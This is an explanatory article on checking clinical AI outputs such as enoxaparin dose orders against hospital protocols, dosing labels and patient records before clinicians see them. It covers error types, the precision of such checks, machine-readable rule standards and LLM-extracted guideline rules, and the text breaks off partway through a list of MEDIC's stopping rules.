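# Checking clinical AI outputs against protocols and patient-outcome data before clinicians see them

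## Clinical AI outputs, their errors, and where a check can stand

Clinical AI is software that uses a patient's data to produce an output for that patient's care. Some systems are statistical models that calculate a number from the hospital's electronic record. Others are large language models (LLMs), which learn from very large amounts of text to write answers in prose. Both make mistakes, and a clinician with a full ward has little time to look for them. One remedy is to add a separate step that checks the AI's output against a reference before it reaches the clinician. The reference may be a guideline (a professional or national body's published recommendations for treating a condition), a protocol (a hospital's own instructions for a clinical situation, often adapted from a guideline), the patient's record, or data on the treatment and outcomes of past patients.

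How much such a check can catch depends on what the AI produces and on the way in which it goes wrong.

### What the systems produce

An output is anything that a clinical AI system produces for use in care. A risk score is the simplest kind, such as a 12% chance that a patient will develop sepsis within six hours. One patient's outcome can't show that the score is wrong, because a 12% risk is compatible with either outcome, so checking risk scores requires outcomes from many patients. A diagnosis names a condition, which software can compare with the findings in the patient's record. A dose or order is more specific, with a drug, an amount, a route and an interval, and software can check each of these against a limit.

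Written answers, such as a reply to a doctor's question or a summary of a hospital stay, are harder to check because a single false statement may appear among many true ones. Software has to split the text into separate claims before comparing them with a source. A recommendation is an output that proposes an action for a particular patient, whether as an order or as a sentence in a written answer.

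### How outputs go wrong

The simplest error is an impossible value, such as a negative blood pressure, a dose in grams for a drug measured in milligrams, or a diagnosis of prostate cancer in a woman with no prostate. Simple rules catch most of these errors, but language models do not reliably detect them unaided. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* (Heydari and Alavi, 2026) summarises a comparison by Li and colleagues of eight generative systems on clinical pharmacy problems, in which only one system detected that a patient's diagnosis did not fit the patient's sex.

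A hallucination is a statement that the AI presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by its sources. Heydari and Alavi found that researchers use the word for fabricated content, factual errors, faulty reasoning and false citations, which makes rates from different studies hard to compare. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) defines it as any instance in which a model generates misleading medical content, which covers almost every error in this field. The narrower sense, a statement that contradicts its source or has none, is more useful for designing checks because a lookup can find such statements. In one such example from the paper, a model summarising a published case wrongly listed an irregular pulse among the patient's findings in the emergency department.

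Other outputs are correct in general but wrong for the particular patient. For example, a drug may treat the condition and be suggested at the standard dose, but the patient has an allergy, has a second illness or takes another medicine that rules it out. In Li and colleagues' comparison, three quarters of the systems overlooked contraindications (reasons not to give a treatment). The comparison used only four scenarios, so this fraction is a rough estimate.

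The AI can also make errors of omission, leaving out something the patient needs, such as a blood test before the first dose or a warning about driving. *From Guardrails to Compilers*, by Zheng, Chua and colleagues, cites an evaluation in which clinically relevant omissions came to 3.45% and hallucinations to 1.47%. If omissions are also more common than hallucinations elsewhere, that makes checks harder to design. Software can look up a false statement in the output, but to find an omission it needs its own list of what the answer should have contained.

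### An invented case: enoxaparin and weak kidneys

A 78-year-old woman weighing 62 kg is in hospital with a clot in a deep vein of her leg. Her creatinine clearance, a measure of how well the kidneys filter the blood, is 25 mL/min, which counts as severe impairment. An AI system reads her record and proposes the full treatment dose of enoxaparin, an injected drug that hinders clotting. At 1 mg per kilogram of body weight, that is 62 mg every 12 hours.

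The patient and the proposal are invented, but the dosing rule comes from the current US label, Sanofi-Aventis' *ENOXAPARIN SODIUM injection, for subcutaneous and intravenous use* (2026). A standard regimen for a clot like hers is 1 mg/kg every 12 hours, which the label reduces to 1 mg/kg once daily for patients with a creatinine clearance below 30 mL/min. She should therefore receive 62 mg a day, but the AI has proposed 124 mg a day. Weak kidneys clear the drug more slowly, and its main danger is bleeding, which has killed some patients.

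emc's *Inhixa 2,000 IU (20 mg) in 0.2 mL solution for injection*, the entry for one brand of enoxaparin in a UK medicines database, gives the same once-daily dose for clearances from 15 to 30 mL/min. The US dosing table uses that regimen for every clearance under 30, but the UK text advises against the drug below 15, outside dialysis sessions, because data are lacking. A check built on the US table would therefore accept an order that a check built on the UK text would stop. Neither document reduces the dose just above 30, although both advise close observation. A patient whose clearance moves from 29 to 31 between two blood tests crosses that threshold without any real change in her kidneys.

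The case is useful because the proposed dose looks ordinary. For most adults of her weight with the same clot, 62 mg every 12 hours is correct. A check that only compared the dose with the usual range for enoxaparin would let it through. Her age would not reveal the error either, because the US label calls for no age-based reduction in this condition unless kidney function is impaired. A person or an automated check can find the error only by comparing the order with the laboratory result.

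### From the record to the screen

The record holds the woman's age and weight, the scan report that shows the clot, and a creatinine clearance that the hospital's software calculated from this morning's blood test. The AI reads some or all of this and writes its proposal. If the proposal is in prose, another program has to convert it into fields: enoxaparin, 62 mg, under the skin, every 12 hours. The check takes those fields, fetches her latest clearance from the record, finds the line of the dosing table for clearances below 30, and compares the dosing intervals. The AI proposed 12 hours, but the table gives 24. The check attaches this finding to the order before anything reaches the doctor's screen.

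The check needs to fetch the clearance itself rather than take it from the AI's text. If the AI had misread 25 as 52, its proposal would be consistent with the wrong number, and a check that used that number would miss the error. For drugs that leave the body through the kidneys, Zheng and colleagues likewise say that the rule has to tie the proposed order to the most recent laboratory result, and that a fixed dose limit is not enough.

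Checks can also happen before the end of this path. Some clinical systems are agents, language models that carry out several steps on their own, such as searching the record, calling a calculator and drafting a plan, and any of these steps can go wrong. Zheng and colleagues would apply rules at every step instead of filtering the finished text. They have not built such a system, so there is no evidence yet that it would catch more errors than a check on the finished output. An output check has the practical advantage of working on any AI, including a commercial one whose inner steps the hospital cannot see.

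### Pass, annotate, hold, block

After the comparison, a check can return one of four results. A pass shows the clinician the AI's output alone. An annotation shows the same output with a warning and the reason for it. A hold keeps the output back until a person has reviewed it, and a block stops it altogether. Annotations, holds and blocks all count as flags.

For the woman with the clot, an annotation might read "creatinine clearance 25 mL/min: label dose is 1 mg/kg once daily". The doctor can correct the order in seconds if she reads the line. A hold would send the order to a pharmacist, which protects the patient if the doctor is reading in a hurry. But the clot goes untreated until the pharmacist reviews the order, and at three in the morning the wait may be long. A block would make the doctor write the order herself from scratch.

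The choice depends on how much harm the error could do and whether the rule has exceptions. Zheng and colleagues separate hard contraindications from soft norms. Their example of a hard contraindication is cetuximab, a cancer drug that doctors must not give for metastatic colorectal cancer with an activating mutation in the KRAS gene. Their soft norms include guideline advice that an oncologist may reasonably set aside for a patient who has run out of standard treatments. Clinicians should be able to override soft norms with a recorded reason and a signature. The enoxaparin rule lies between the two. It is the labelled regimen for weak kidneys, but the label also allows for blood tests that track the drug's effect in such patients, and a specialist might have grounds to depart from that regimen. An annotation or a hold therefore seems easier to defend than a block.

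A check could also rewrite the order to once daily. It would then be a second system making recommendations, and its output would need checking as much as the first system's.

### Grounding the AI in a guideline

Developers can also reduce errors through grounding, or retrieval-augmented generation, which is easy to confuse with a check. The software looks up relevant passages from guidelines or other sources and gives them to the language model to use as it writes. This can help a good deal. In their review, Heydari and Alavi report a urology system, by Sriram and colleagues, whose grounded answers were better than the baseline model's in 88.5% of cases. The system also declined to answer a question about a disease the researchers had made up. However, the test had only 150 questions, and only five of the review's 21 sources were empirical.

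Grounding changes what a model is likely to write but does not check the output. A model given the enoxaparin table can still mistakenly copy the regimen for healthy kidneys. Kim and colleagues found that search and step-by-step reasoning lowered hallucination rates, but not to near zero, and that retrieval helped less when a model failed to reconcile the retrieved text with what it had learned in training.

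In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can identify and follow clinical guidelines using only what they learned in training. They collected 3,418 guidelines published since 2015 by bodies in nine countries and regions and by two international organisations, and used an LLM to extract 32,155 recommendations from them. For each recommendation, another LLM wrote a patient-clinician conversation in which the clinician applies it. The researchers then gave eight models two tasks. In the detection task, a model read the whole conversation and had to state the recommendation it contained and the guideline it came from. In the adherence task, the conversation stopped just before the clinician applied the recommendation, and the model had to write the next reply without instructions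 or a guideline to consult. Another LLM, GPT-4o, judged whether the reply contained the recommendation.

| Model | Recommendation detected | Guideline title correct | Recommendation applied | Applied, safety-critical subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 29.7% | 63.2% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 13.2% | 50.0% | 48.7% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 71.1% | 4.8% | 49.3% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.8% | 8.0% | 45.9% | 44.3% |
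| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 7.9% | 41.8% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.0% | 4.2% | 37.3% | 32.9% |
| Huatuo-o1-7B | 77.3% | 3.6% | 29.5% | 25.1% |
| Llama3-8B | 79.4% | 5.3% | 21.8% | 16.7% |

Every model scored lower on applying recommendations than on detecting them. The highest score for applying was 63.2%, and the lowest for detecting was 71.1%. The safety-critical subset holds 6,632 recommendations where an omission, a delay or a mistake could lead to severe harm within hours or days. All eight models detected a larger share of recommendations in this subset than in the full set, but applied a smaller share. DeepSeek-R1 detected the recommendation in more than 90% of these conversations and applied it in fewer than half.

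Tan and colleagues call this a "know-do" gap, but that name probably overstates what the models know. In the detection task the recommendation is already in the text, so a high score may reflect careful reading more than memory. The adherence scores are rough too. Human annotators gave half marks to about 44% of a sample of replies, but the automatic judge could only score each of those zero or one. The judge agreed well with the annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.70, where 1 is perfect), but that figure covers only the replies the annotators found clear-cut. A reply that sensibly asked the patient another question first would also score zero. The conversations are synthetic, and the models date from April 2024 to August 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

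Even with generous allowances, models that had very probably been trained on much of this guideline text often omitted the recommended step from the reply where it belonged. The models also scored low on guideline titles, so a check has to find the relevant guideline itself rather than depend on the AI to name it.

### How many flags are right

A check makes two kinds of mistake. A miss is a wrong output that it lets through, and a false alarm is a correct output that it flags. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of wrong outputs that the check flags. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are wrong. A check can have high sensitivity but poor precision if it flags most of the wrong outputs along with a larger number of correct ones.

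In a hypothetical example, an AI makes 10,000 recommendations, 200 of which would harm the patient. The check catches 80% of the harmful recommendations and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones.

| | Harmful | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 490 | 650 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 9,310 | 9,350 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The check catches 160 of the 200 harmful recommendations and misses 40. It also flags 490 sound ones, because 5% of 9,800 is 490. Of its 650 flags 160 are right, which gives a precision of 24.6%, or about one in four. Someone who hears "5% false alarms" may expect nineteen flags in twenty to be right. But the 5% applies to the sound recommendations, and there are 49 of those for every harmful one. In general, if *p* is the share of harmful outputs (the base rate), *s* the sensitivity and *f* the share of sound outputs that the check flags, then

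precision = *s p* / (*s p* + *f* (1 − *p*)).

Raising the sensitivity from 80% to 95% catches 30 more harmful recommendations, which is well worth having, but by the formula it raises precision only to 28%. Cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% instead raises precision to 62%. If a fifth of the AI's recommendations were harmful, 80% of the original check's flags would be correct.

Precision also affects which result the check should return. If the check holds every flagged order, pharmacists have 650 to review, and three quarters of those are sound orders for patients who are waiting. If it blocks them all, 490 patients lose a sound recommendation. An annotation only takes time to read, but doctors who see three false warnings for every true one may stop reading them. In this example, about one in 230 unflagged recommendations is harmful, compared with one in 50 without the check, but the 40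 harmful orders it misses reach the screen unmarked and look as if they had been cleared.

Grounding also changes these numbers. If it halves the harmful recommendations to 100, the same check catches 80 of them and raises 495 false alarms, so only one flag in seven is right. Patients are safer, since 20 harmful recommendations get through instead of 40, but the doctors who deal with the flags will find the check less worth their attention. A hospital that installs a better AI therefore has to measure the precision of its checks again.

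## Writing a hospital protocol as rules a computer can apply

Before software can check the enoxaparin order, someone has to rewrite the dosing instruction as a rule it can apply. Hospitals write their protocols for people. A typical sentence, invented for this example, is "In severe renal impairment, give treatment-dose enoxaparin as 1 mg/kg once daily." A doctor or nurse fills in what the sentence leaves out, often without noticing. Software can't, so whoever writes the rule has to settle each of those points in advance.

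### From a sentence to a rule

The rule has to run whenever a person or an AI system proposes treatment-dose enoxaparin, and whenever a new blood result arrives. If it ran only on new orders, it would miss a patient whose kidneys were healthy when the drug was ordered on Monday but failed on Wednesday. The rule needs a definition of "treatment-dose" because doctors also give smaller doses to prevent clots, and those have their own reduced regimen for weak kidneys. It can take the reason for treatment from the order, if the order form has a field for it.

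"Severe renal impairment" becomes a creatinine clearance below 30 mL/min, the US label's threshold. Laboratories measure creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and software estimates the clearance from it. For women, the usual Cockcroft–Gault formula is

clearance = 0.85 × (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine),

with weight in kilograms and creatinine in mg/dL. For the 78-year-old woman of 62 kg, a clearance of 25 corresponds to a creatinine of about 1.8 mg/dL. Many laboratories report a different estimate, the eGFR, which assumes a standard body size. Zheng and colleagues phrase their own example of a kidney rule in eGFR, with the same cut-off of 30, but the two estimates can fall on opposite sides of it. At a creatinine of 1.7 mg/dL, this woman's clearance would be about 27, while the 2021 version of the standard eGFR equation gives about 30.5. A rule that read the eGFR would let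 the twice-daily dose through.

Confusing units can do more damage. British laboratories report creatinine in micromoles per litre, and her 1.8 mg/dL is about 160 on that scale. If the software read 1.8 as micromoles per litre, the formula would return a clearance above 2,000 mL/min, which no kidney can reach, and the rule would not trigger. The rule therefore has to store a unit with every number and reject impossible values.

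The protocol sentence also sets no limit on how old the blood test result can be. A hospital might accept results up to 48 hours old for an acutely ill inpatient, and an outpatient clinic might accept results up to a month old. The written rule could then look like this.

| Part of the rule | Content |
|---|---|
| Trigger | New or changed order for treatment-dose enoxaparin, or a new creatinine result in a patient with such an order |
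| Patient data | Creatinine, age, sex, weight, dialysis status, reason for treatment |
| Units | Clearance in mL/min, dose in mg per kg of body weight per 24 hours |
| Time window | Latest creatinine, no more than 48 hours old |
| Condition | Clearance below 30 and a total dose above 1.1 mg/kg in 24 hours |
| Exclusions | Dialysis; clearance below 15 (separate rule); a specialist adjusting the dose by blood tests |
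| Permitted action | Annotate the order or hold it for a pharmacist; never rewrite it |
| Source and version | US label, 2026, for the dose; UK product text for the limit of 15; hospital protocol version 3, with an owner and a review date |

The 1.1 in the condition allows for rounding. A 58 kg patient may well get a 60 mg syringe, which is slightly more than 1 mg/kg, and a strict limit would flag every such order. Almost none of these decisions appear in the original sentence, and several are clinical ones that a programmer shouldn't make alone.

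### Arden Syntax, CQL and PlanDefinition

Arden Syntax, a standard from the early 1990s, stores each rule as a separate text file called a Medical Logic Module. One part of the file records the author, version and date, and another records the purpose and sources. The working part lists the data to fetch, the event that starts the rule, the logic and the action. Every row of the table above has a place in it. Fetching the data is difficult because the standard doesn't specify how a hospital's database names a creatinine result, so the rule's author writes the local query inside curly braces. A second hospital can copy the logic but has to rewrite the queries in the braces.

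Clinical Quality Language (CQL), from the health-data standards body HL7, expresses conditions and calculations. A condition might read `"Latest clearance" < 30 'mL/min'`, where the quoted name refers to a definition elsewhere in the same file. CQL usually reads patient data in FHIR, HL7's common format for health records, which gives a laboratory result the same structure in every hospital that uses it. CQL cannot state when a rule should run or what should follow. PlanDefinition, a type of FHIR document, adds this by listing triggers, conditions (often written in CQL) and proposed actions, along with a version, a status and dates of validity. Another standard, CDS Hooks, lets the record system call a rule service at a set moment, such as when a doctor opens a chart or signs an order, and display the card the service returns.

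These standards reduce the work of sharing rules but don't remove it. Two hospitals may use different codes for the same blood test, and one may record dialysis as a procedure while the other mentions it only in nursing notes. *PathWISE* (Abioye, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used language models to turn flowcharts of five British cancer pathways into CQL. The models could use only codes from an approved dictionary and had to mark anything else for a person to map. On the lung cancer pathway alone, one configuration left 31 concepts unmapped. When a hospital imports a rule, its clinicians also have to agree to the other hospital's threshold, exclusions and choice of action.

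### When the creatinine result is missing

Suppose the laboratory has not yet reported the woman's creatinine. Some rule systems treat anything missing from the record as false, which logicians call the closed-world assumption. In such a system, "Her clearance is below 30" is false, so the rule does not fire and 62 mg every 12 hours passes just as it would for a patient with healthy kidneys. *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* (Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule language that works this way. It warns that hospital records are often incomplete, and that software has to distinguish a finding the patient does not have from one that nobody has recorded.

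CQL has a third value, null, for missing data, so a comparison with a missing number returns null instead of false. A carelessly worded rule can still return false. For example, if a rule checks whether any clearance result below 30 exists and the patient has no clearance results, CQL searches an empty list and returns false.

*Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (Fan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes VerClin, a system that uses four values. They apply to the statement "clearance is below 30" as follows.

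| Value | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entailed | The evidence supports the statement | Today's clearance is 25 |
| Contradicted | The evidence opposes it | Today's clearance is 80 |
| Both | Some evidence supports it and some opposes it | Today's clearance is 25, but today's note gives it as 80 |
| Unknown | No evidence settles it | No result |

Negating a rule's condition swaps entailed and contradicted, but an unknown condition stays unknown. If "clearance is below 30" is unknown, then "clearance is 30 or above" is also unknown, so the software has no basis for treating the kidneys as normal.

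When a rule joins conditions with "and", the whole is contradicted if any part is contradicted, and entailed only if every part is entailed. If neither applies, the whole is "both" when any part is "both", and unknown otherwise. The proposed dose of 2 mg/kg a day is above the limit, so that part is entailed, but the clearance is unknown, so the combined condition is unknown. If the AI had proposed 1 mg/kg once daily, the dose part would be contradicted, and the order could pass this rule without waiting for the laboratory to report the clearance. When a rule joins conditions with "or", one entailed part makes the whole entailed.

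VerClin has a separate convention for exclusions. A proved exclusion cancels the match, conflicting evidence about an exclusion leaves the match unresolved, and an unknown exclusion changes nothing. For the woman with a clearance of 25, a warning would still appear if nobody had recorded whether she was on dialysis. That seems right for a warning, but in a rule that recommends a drug, the same convention would let the recommendation stand even if the patient's allergies were unknown. A hospital that borrows this logic should therefore decide how to treat unknown values separately for each exclusion.

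The hospital also has to decide what the check does with an unknown. VerClin passes on guidance only when it has proved the guidance's trigger. A dose check that did the same would let the twice-daily order through without a warning, and the extra truth values would make no difference. The check has to request a creatinine test or hold the order. The clinicians behind an Australian system for sorting COVID-19 patients by risk similarly gave it a separate "uncertain" level for missing or incomplete data, alongside red, amber and green (Sivasothy, Bingham and colleagues, 2026, *Large language models and conditional rules in clinical decision support systems*).

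### Language models as rule writers

Writing rules like the one for enoxaparin takes experts' time. Abioye and colleagues cite CAREPATH, a European project in which experts had to help write 296 such rules. Language models can now draft these rules from guideline text, and VerClin and MedGuideX both do this, for quite different purposes.

In VerClin, a language model reads each guideline passage and lists the conditions that should trigger it, graded strong, moderate or weak. It also records the passage's exclusions and a priority from critical to low. Another step breaks the user's conversation into claims, each with a subject, a time and the exact words that support it, so that a mother's heart attack isn't attributed to the patient. A fixed program then matches rules to claims. If an unknown could change the result, a language model may judge it from the quoted evidence, and the program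 runs again. Other models, acting as specialists, discard guidance that doesn't suit the case.

VerClin then sorts what remains by the sum

1 + priority rank + trigger rank,

where priority runs from 0 (critical) to 3 (low) and trigger strength from 0 (strong) to 2 (weak). Lower totals come first. Critical guidance with only a weak trigger scores 3 and goes ahead of low-priority guidance with a strong trigger, which scores 4. Fan and colleagues illustrate the purpose with an invented man who has chest tightness, a normal first heart test, a recent 13-hour flight and a sore calf. A clot in the lung may be unlikely, but guidance about it should still come early.

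All of this happens before GPT-5.2 writes the answer. The model is prompted to include the selected guidance, but no later step tests whether it did, and Fan and colleagues do not claim to check the finished output. VerClin is therefore closer to grounding than to an output check, although a hospital could use its matching program as part of one.

VerClin's benchmark results need similar caution because Fan and colleagues built its guideline catalogues from material supplied with the benchmarks and corrected its rules using failures on the same benchmarks. They describe the results as fitted. On HealthBench Professional, a set of clinicians' conversations with AI, VerClin scored 74.4 with those corrections and 69.5 without them, while GPT-5.2 with five retrieved guideline passages scored 69.9. The corrected version tied with GPT-5.2 on a smaller set of reasoning and safety questions. Fan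 and colleagues did not evaluate errors in the extracted rules.

MedGuideX, by Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026), converts guideline text into program code. A language model extracts recommendations that link a condition to an action. It turns each into a decision tree, with tests such as "age 65 or over" at the branching points and a recommendation at the end of each path. Software then compiles the tree into a short Python function. Of 4,750 candidate recommendations from 841 American guideline documents, 3,796 were usable and 2,793 became working functions. About a quarter of the usable recommendations were lost, nearly all because the tree was incomplete, unclear or unsupported by the text. The filters were automatic and a language model judged the trees, so passing is only weak evidence that a function is clinically correct.

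Shen and colleagues used the functions to train a model, not to check anything at the bedside. They ran the functions on made-up patients to produce questions with known answers, including questions about how the answer changes when one fact changes. Training on these questions raised average accuracy on four medical benchmarks from 53.3% to 58.8%. Training the same base model on the plain guideline text lowered it to 48.5%, which suggests that the model learned something from the branching structure that it couldn't learn from the prose alone. The trained model doesn't run the functions, so a hospital would have to check its outputs like those of any other AI.

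*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared MedDEx, in which fixed code picks the path through a guideline, with small language models that read the guideline and chose the path themselves. In MedDEx, the language model only extracts the patient's facts and words the answer. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 helped write the code, and the researchers tested and reviewed it. With the same base model, MedDEx reached the reference conclusion in 96.3% of cases on one benchmark, against 83.7% for the best alternative. On another benchmark, where several options often remained open after the rules had run, the gain was under half a percentage point.

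### How often the extracted rules are right

Gupta and colleagues come closest to directly measuring how accurately a model translates guidelines into rules. They used Claude Opus 4.5 to translate pancreatic and lung cancer guidelines from NICE, which issues national guidance for England and Wales. The model listed the medical terms, then the relations between them, then the rules. Three clinicians compared every rule with the original statement and judged 54.8% of the lung cancer translations fully correct on average. The pancreatic rules scored higher, but the examples in the prompts came from the pancreatic guideline. A simpler method, in which the model wrote the rules in one step, scored 58.2% on lung cancer, a difference that chance could easily explain.

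Most of the errors were omissions. The model dropped the word "urgent", or wrote that a patient needs surveillance without saying for what. It couldn't express "offer a pancreatic protocol CT scan before draining the bile duct", because it didn't represent the drainage as a separate step. Invented content was rare, with a single case in the pancreatic rules. Omissions are hard to catch because a rule with a missing qualifier still runs and looks sensible, so a reviewer finds the gap only by comparing the rule with its source.

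The researchers also ran the pancreatic rules on 20 short case descriptions and compared the results with those of a clinician-validated rule set. On average, 89% of the recommendations the rules produced were correct, but they produced only 77% of the recommendations they should have. Gupta and colleagues attribute most of these errors to the language model leaving out or adding facts when it extracted them from the case descriptions. In Lu and colleagues' lung cancer cases, MedDEx also used fixed rules to work out the tumour stage, but even with its best base model it got the exact stage right in only about 30% of cases, probably because the small model misread the findings. An enoxaparin rule avoids many of these errors if it can read the creatinine as a number from a database.

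Models do worse when they have no guideline to work from. Sivasothy and colleagues asked eight models to write triage rules for COVID-19 and compared them with the Australian clinicians' own rules on 3,277 assessments of 109 patients. Even with the list of variables in the prompt, average agreement ranged from 31.6% to 81.7%, depending on the model and the style of prompt. They did not compare the rules with patient outcomes, and the models were older than the one Gupta and colleagues used. Sivasothy and colleagues propose using the models' rules as a first draft for clinicians to correct, and the better rule sets could still save time that way.

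Successful compilation is very weak evidence that a protocol has been translated correctly. All 15 CQL libraries in Abioye and colleagues' study compiled, meaning that the official translation software accepted them, but steps that couldn't be translated became the constant "false", which also compiles. The share of flowchart steps that passed an audit for clear, computable meaning was 48.9% with Claude, 37.4% with a mixture of models and 6.0% with Gemini. The auditor was itself a language model, and the wide spread on the same five pathways suggests that the result depends heavily on how strict the auditor was.

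### Vague wording

This audit listed 544 problems across its three configurations, and 431 of them were ambiguous wording. One box in the lung pathway refers to patients at "high risk of lung cancer" without giving a threshold. Another depends on "further investigation indicated", which is a matter of judgement. Reviewers at NHS England, working separately on the same documents, listed 37 problems, including four cases of ambiguous wording. Experts may overlook such phrases because they know what is meant.

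Other problems are errors or rules missing from the text. Both reviews found contradictory thresholds for a stool test in the colorectal pathway. In the lung pathway, red boxes mark treatment milestones at day 28 and day 49, but no sentence states the rule, so software that reads only text would miss it.

When a protocol contains a vague phrase, the rule's author can ask the responsible clinicians for a number, record who chose it and accept that some cases near the threshold will be decided arbitrarily, or can leave the phrase out of the rules. Zheng and colleagues propose encoding only the near-deterministic part of a guideline and keeping passages that call for judgement out of the hard rules. In the enoxaparin example, the rule can include "below 30 mL/min" but not the advice to observe patients closely just above 30, though the check could display that advice. Abioye and colleagues write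 "false" for a step that can't be translated, which repeats the closed-world error unless the software also shows the clinician what it could not assess. Their software attaches a request for human review. In a trial on 25 invented patients, it chose the expected path for 18 and attached a request to all of the other seven.

### Local versions and outdated rules

A hospital may have good reasons to depart from a national guideline. Suppose its kidney specialists want patients with a clearance below 20 to receive unfractionated heparin, a related drug that the kidneys hardly clear, while the national text allows once-daily enoxaparin down to 15. For a patient at 18, a check that held both rules would approve enoxaparin under one and flag it under the other. Someone has to decide which rule takes precedence and record the reason, or the result may depend on which rule happens to run last. (A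 patient with two illnesses can also fall under two protocols that conflict, and precedence between national and local rules does not settle that.)

Two guidelines can give different instructions without conflicting. *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning* (Bhatt and Zitnik, 2026) compares British and Brazilian guidance on a blood test for heart damage, which use different steps but lead to the same answer. To find real conflicts, a hospital can run the national and local rules on the same patients and look for cases where the permitted actions differ.

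*Expertise Is What We Want* (2025) describes a system that stores each guideline or local protocol as a separate knowledge base. The rules stay in English, and a language model, OpenAI's o1, applies them. Updating a guideline then requires only editing its text, which any clinician can read. The drawback is that the language model again has to follow the logic itself, and Lu and colleagues found small models less reliable at that than fixed code. Their comparison did not test whether this gap persists in the strongest models.

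Guidelines change often. Zheng and colleagues note that NCCN, an American network of cancer centres, revises its cancer guidelines several times a year. In January and April 2026, while Gupta and colleagues' paper was under review, NICE updated one of the guidelines they had used. A computer rule stays the same until someone changes it, even if its guideline has been updated. If a new label moved the enoxaparin threshold from 30 to 35, the old rule would still pass the full dose for a patient at 32, and clinicians would believe the dose had been properly checked. Outdated rules also cause false alarms. If an AI correctly followed a newly approved higher dose, the old rule would flag it every time.

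The last row of the table records the rule's source and version to prevent this. When a guideline changes, the hospital can search for every rule that cites it. If a rule's review isn't confirmed by the due date, the rule can go to its owner. Switching it off automatically would remove protection that may still be sound. Zheng and colleagues propose shared rule packages with fixed version numbers. Before switching to a new version, a hospital could run it and the old one on past patients' data and compare the results. The hospital also has to keep old versions, because an auditor reviewing an order from last year needs the rule that applied that day.

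## Checking doses and orders against rules

Once a hospital has written its rules, software has to apply them to every order the AI proposes. The software must identify the drug, find the rules for it, fetch the patient's data and combine results that may conflict.

### The steps in order

Before an order can be checked, a program called a parser has to extract the drug, dose, route and frequency from the AI's prose as separate fields. The prose can be ambiguous. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "500 mg before procedure", which doesn't state the number of tablets or the route. The parser should copy what the AI wrote, including any errors. If the AI proposes enoxaparin every 2 hours and the parser changes this to every 12 hours, the check will approve a different order from the one on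 the doctor's screen. If the parser finds no frequency, or two different doses, the check should hold the order.

The check then looks up the drug in a catalogue that lists each product's active ingredient, strength, form and usual route. This step links the brand name Inhixa and its ingredient enoxaparin to the same rules, and it exposes impossible combinations such as a tablet to be rubbed on the skin. Pais and colleagues describe Amazon Pharmacy's catalogue, which combines two public US databases with the company's own, updates daily and covers about 99% of the pharmacy's medications. A product missing from the catalogue has no rules attached, so an order for it would pass every later test unless the check holds the order.

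Next, the check fetches the patient's weight, latest creatinine, illnesses, allergies, other medicines and reason for treatment from the record. Before using them, it can test the order against absolute limits, which are the same for every patient and so work even when the record is empty. Methotrexate shows why they matter. Pais and colleagues warn that someone who copies "20 mg once weekly" as "20 mg once daily" can cause a fatal collapse in the patient's blood cells. A limit on the weekly total would catch this. (Hospitals can also learn what is unusual from past prescriptions, which is a different method.)

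Patient-specific limits come next, and several may match the same order. *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that first looks for a dosing rule matching the patient's exact profile, such as age 65 with a clearance of 25. If it finds none, it tries a broader rule, such as one for any kidney impairment, and finally the standard adult dose. Using the standard dose would be unsafe for a patient whose clearance is missing, so the program is designed to report missing data as an "information gap".

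The software then checks the drug against everything else the patient takes. In a case from Zhu and colleagues, a woman takes abemaciclib for breast cancer and rifampin for tuberculosis. Both doses are ordinary, but rifampin makes the body break down abemaciclib faster. Checking for allergies and contraindications requires a similar search through related concepts. To block an order for amoxicillin for a patient allergic to penicillin, the software needs data that list amoxicillin as a penicillin. Zhu and colleagues store these links in a graph, a network of connected drugs and conditions, and store numerical limits in database tables.

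The table shows these steps for the 78-year-old woman's order. It adds two invented details: a hospital limit of 200 mg per dose and a prescription for ibuprofen, a painkiller that raises the risk of bleeding.

| Step | What the check finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Parse the order | Enoxaparin, 62 mg, under the skin, every 12 hours | Continue |
| Match the catalogue | Enoxaparin sodium injection; route fits | Continue |
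| Fetch patient data | 62 kg; clearance 25 mL/min this morning; clot in a leg vein; no dialysis | Continue |
| Absolute limit | 62 mg is below 200 mg | Pass |
| Patient-specific limit | 2 × 62 mg / 62 kg = 2.0 mg/kg in 24 hours; the rule allows 1.1 | Hold |
| Interactions | Ibuprofen also promotes bleeding | Annotate |
| Contraindications | No coded reaction to heparin | Pass |

The strictest result determines what happens to the order, so the check holds it for a pharmacist. The check should still run every test and show every reason. If it stopped at the kidney rule, the pharmacist might correct the dose and send the order on without learning about the ibuprofen.

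### MEDIC at Amazon Pharmacy

Stopping at an unclear order can matter more than how well the software reads orders. MEDIC, a system that Pais and colleagues built for Amazon Pharmacy, is an early example. When a technician retypes a prescriber's directions in standard wording, MEDIC suggests the wording. A pharmacist then verifies the directions. An error that the pharmacist sends back for correction is called a near-miss.

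It works in three stages. Hundreds of fixed patterns first clean up abbreviations and misspellings. A small language model, DistilBERT, then picks out the verb, dose, route, frequency and any further instructions. Finally, fixed code assembles these parts into a sentence with the help of the catalogue. It makes no suggestion if any of five stopping rules applies:

1. An extracted value conflicts with the catalogue, such as "apply" for a tablet.
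2. The model has extracted more than one value for the same part.
3. There is a dose but no verb, for a drug that needs one.
4. There is no frequency.
5. The drug is a tablet or capsule and there is no dose.

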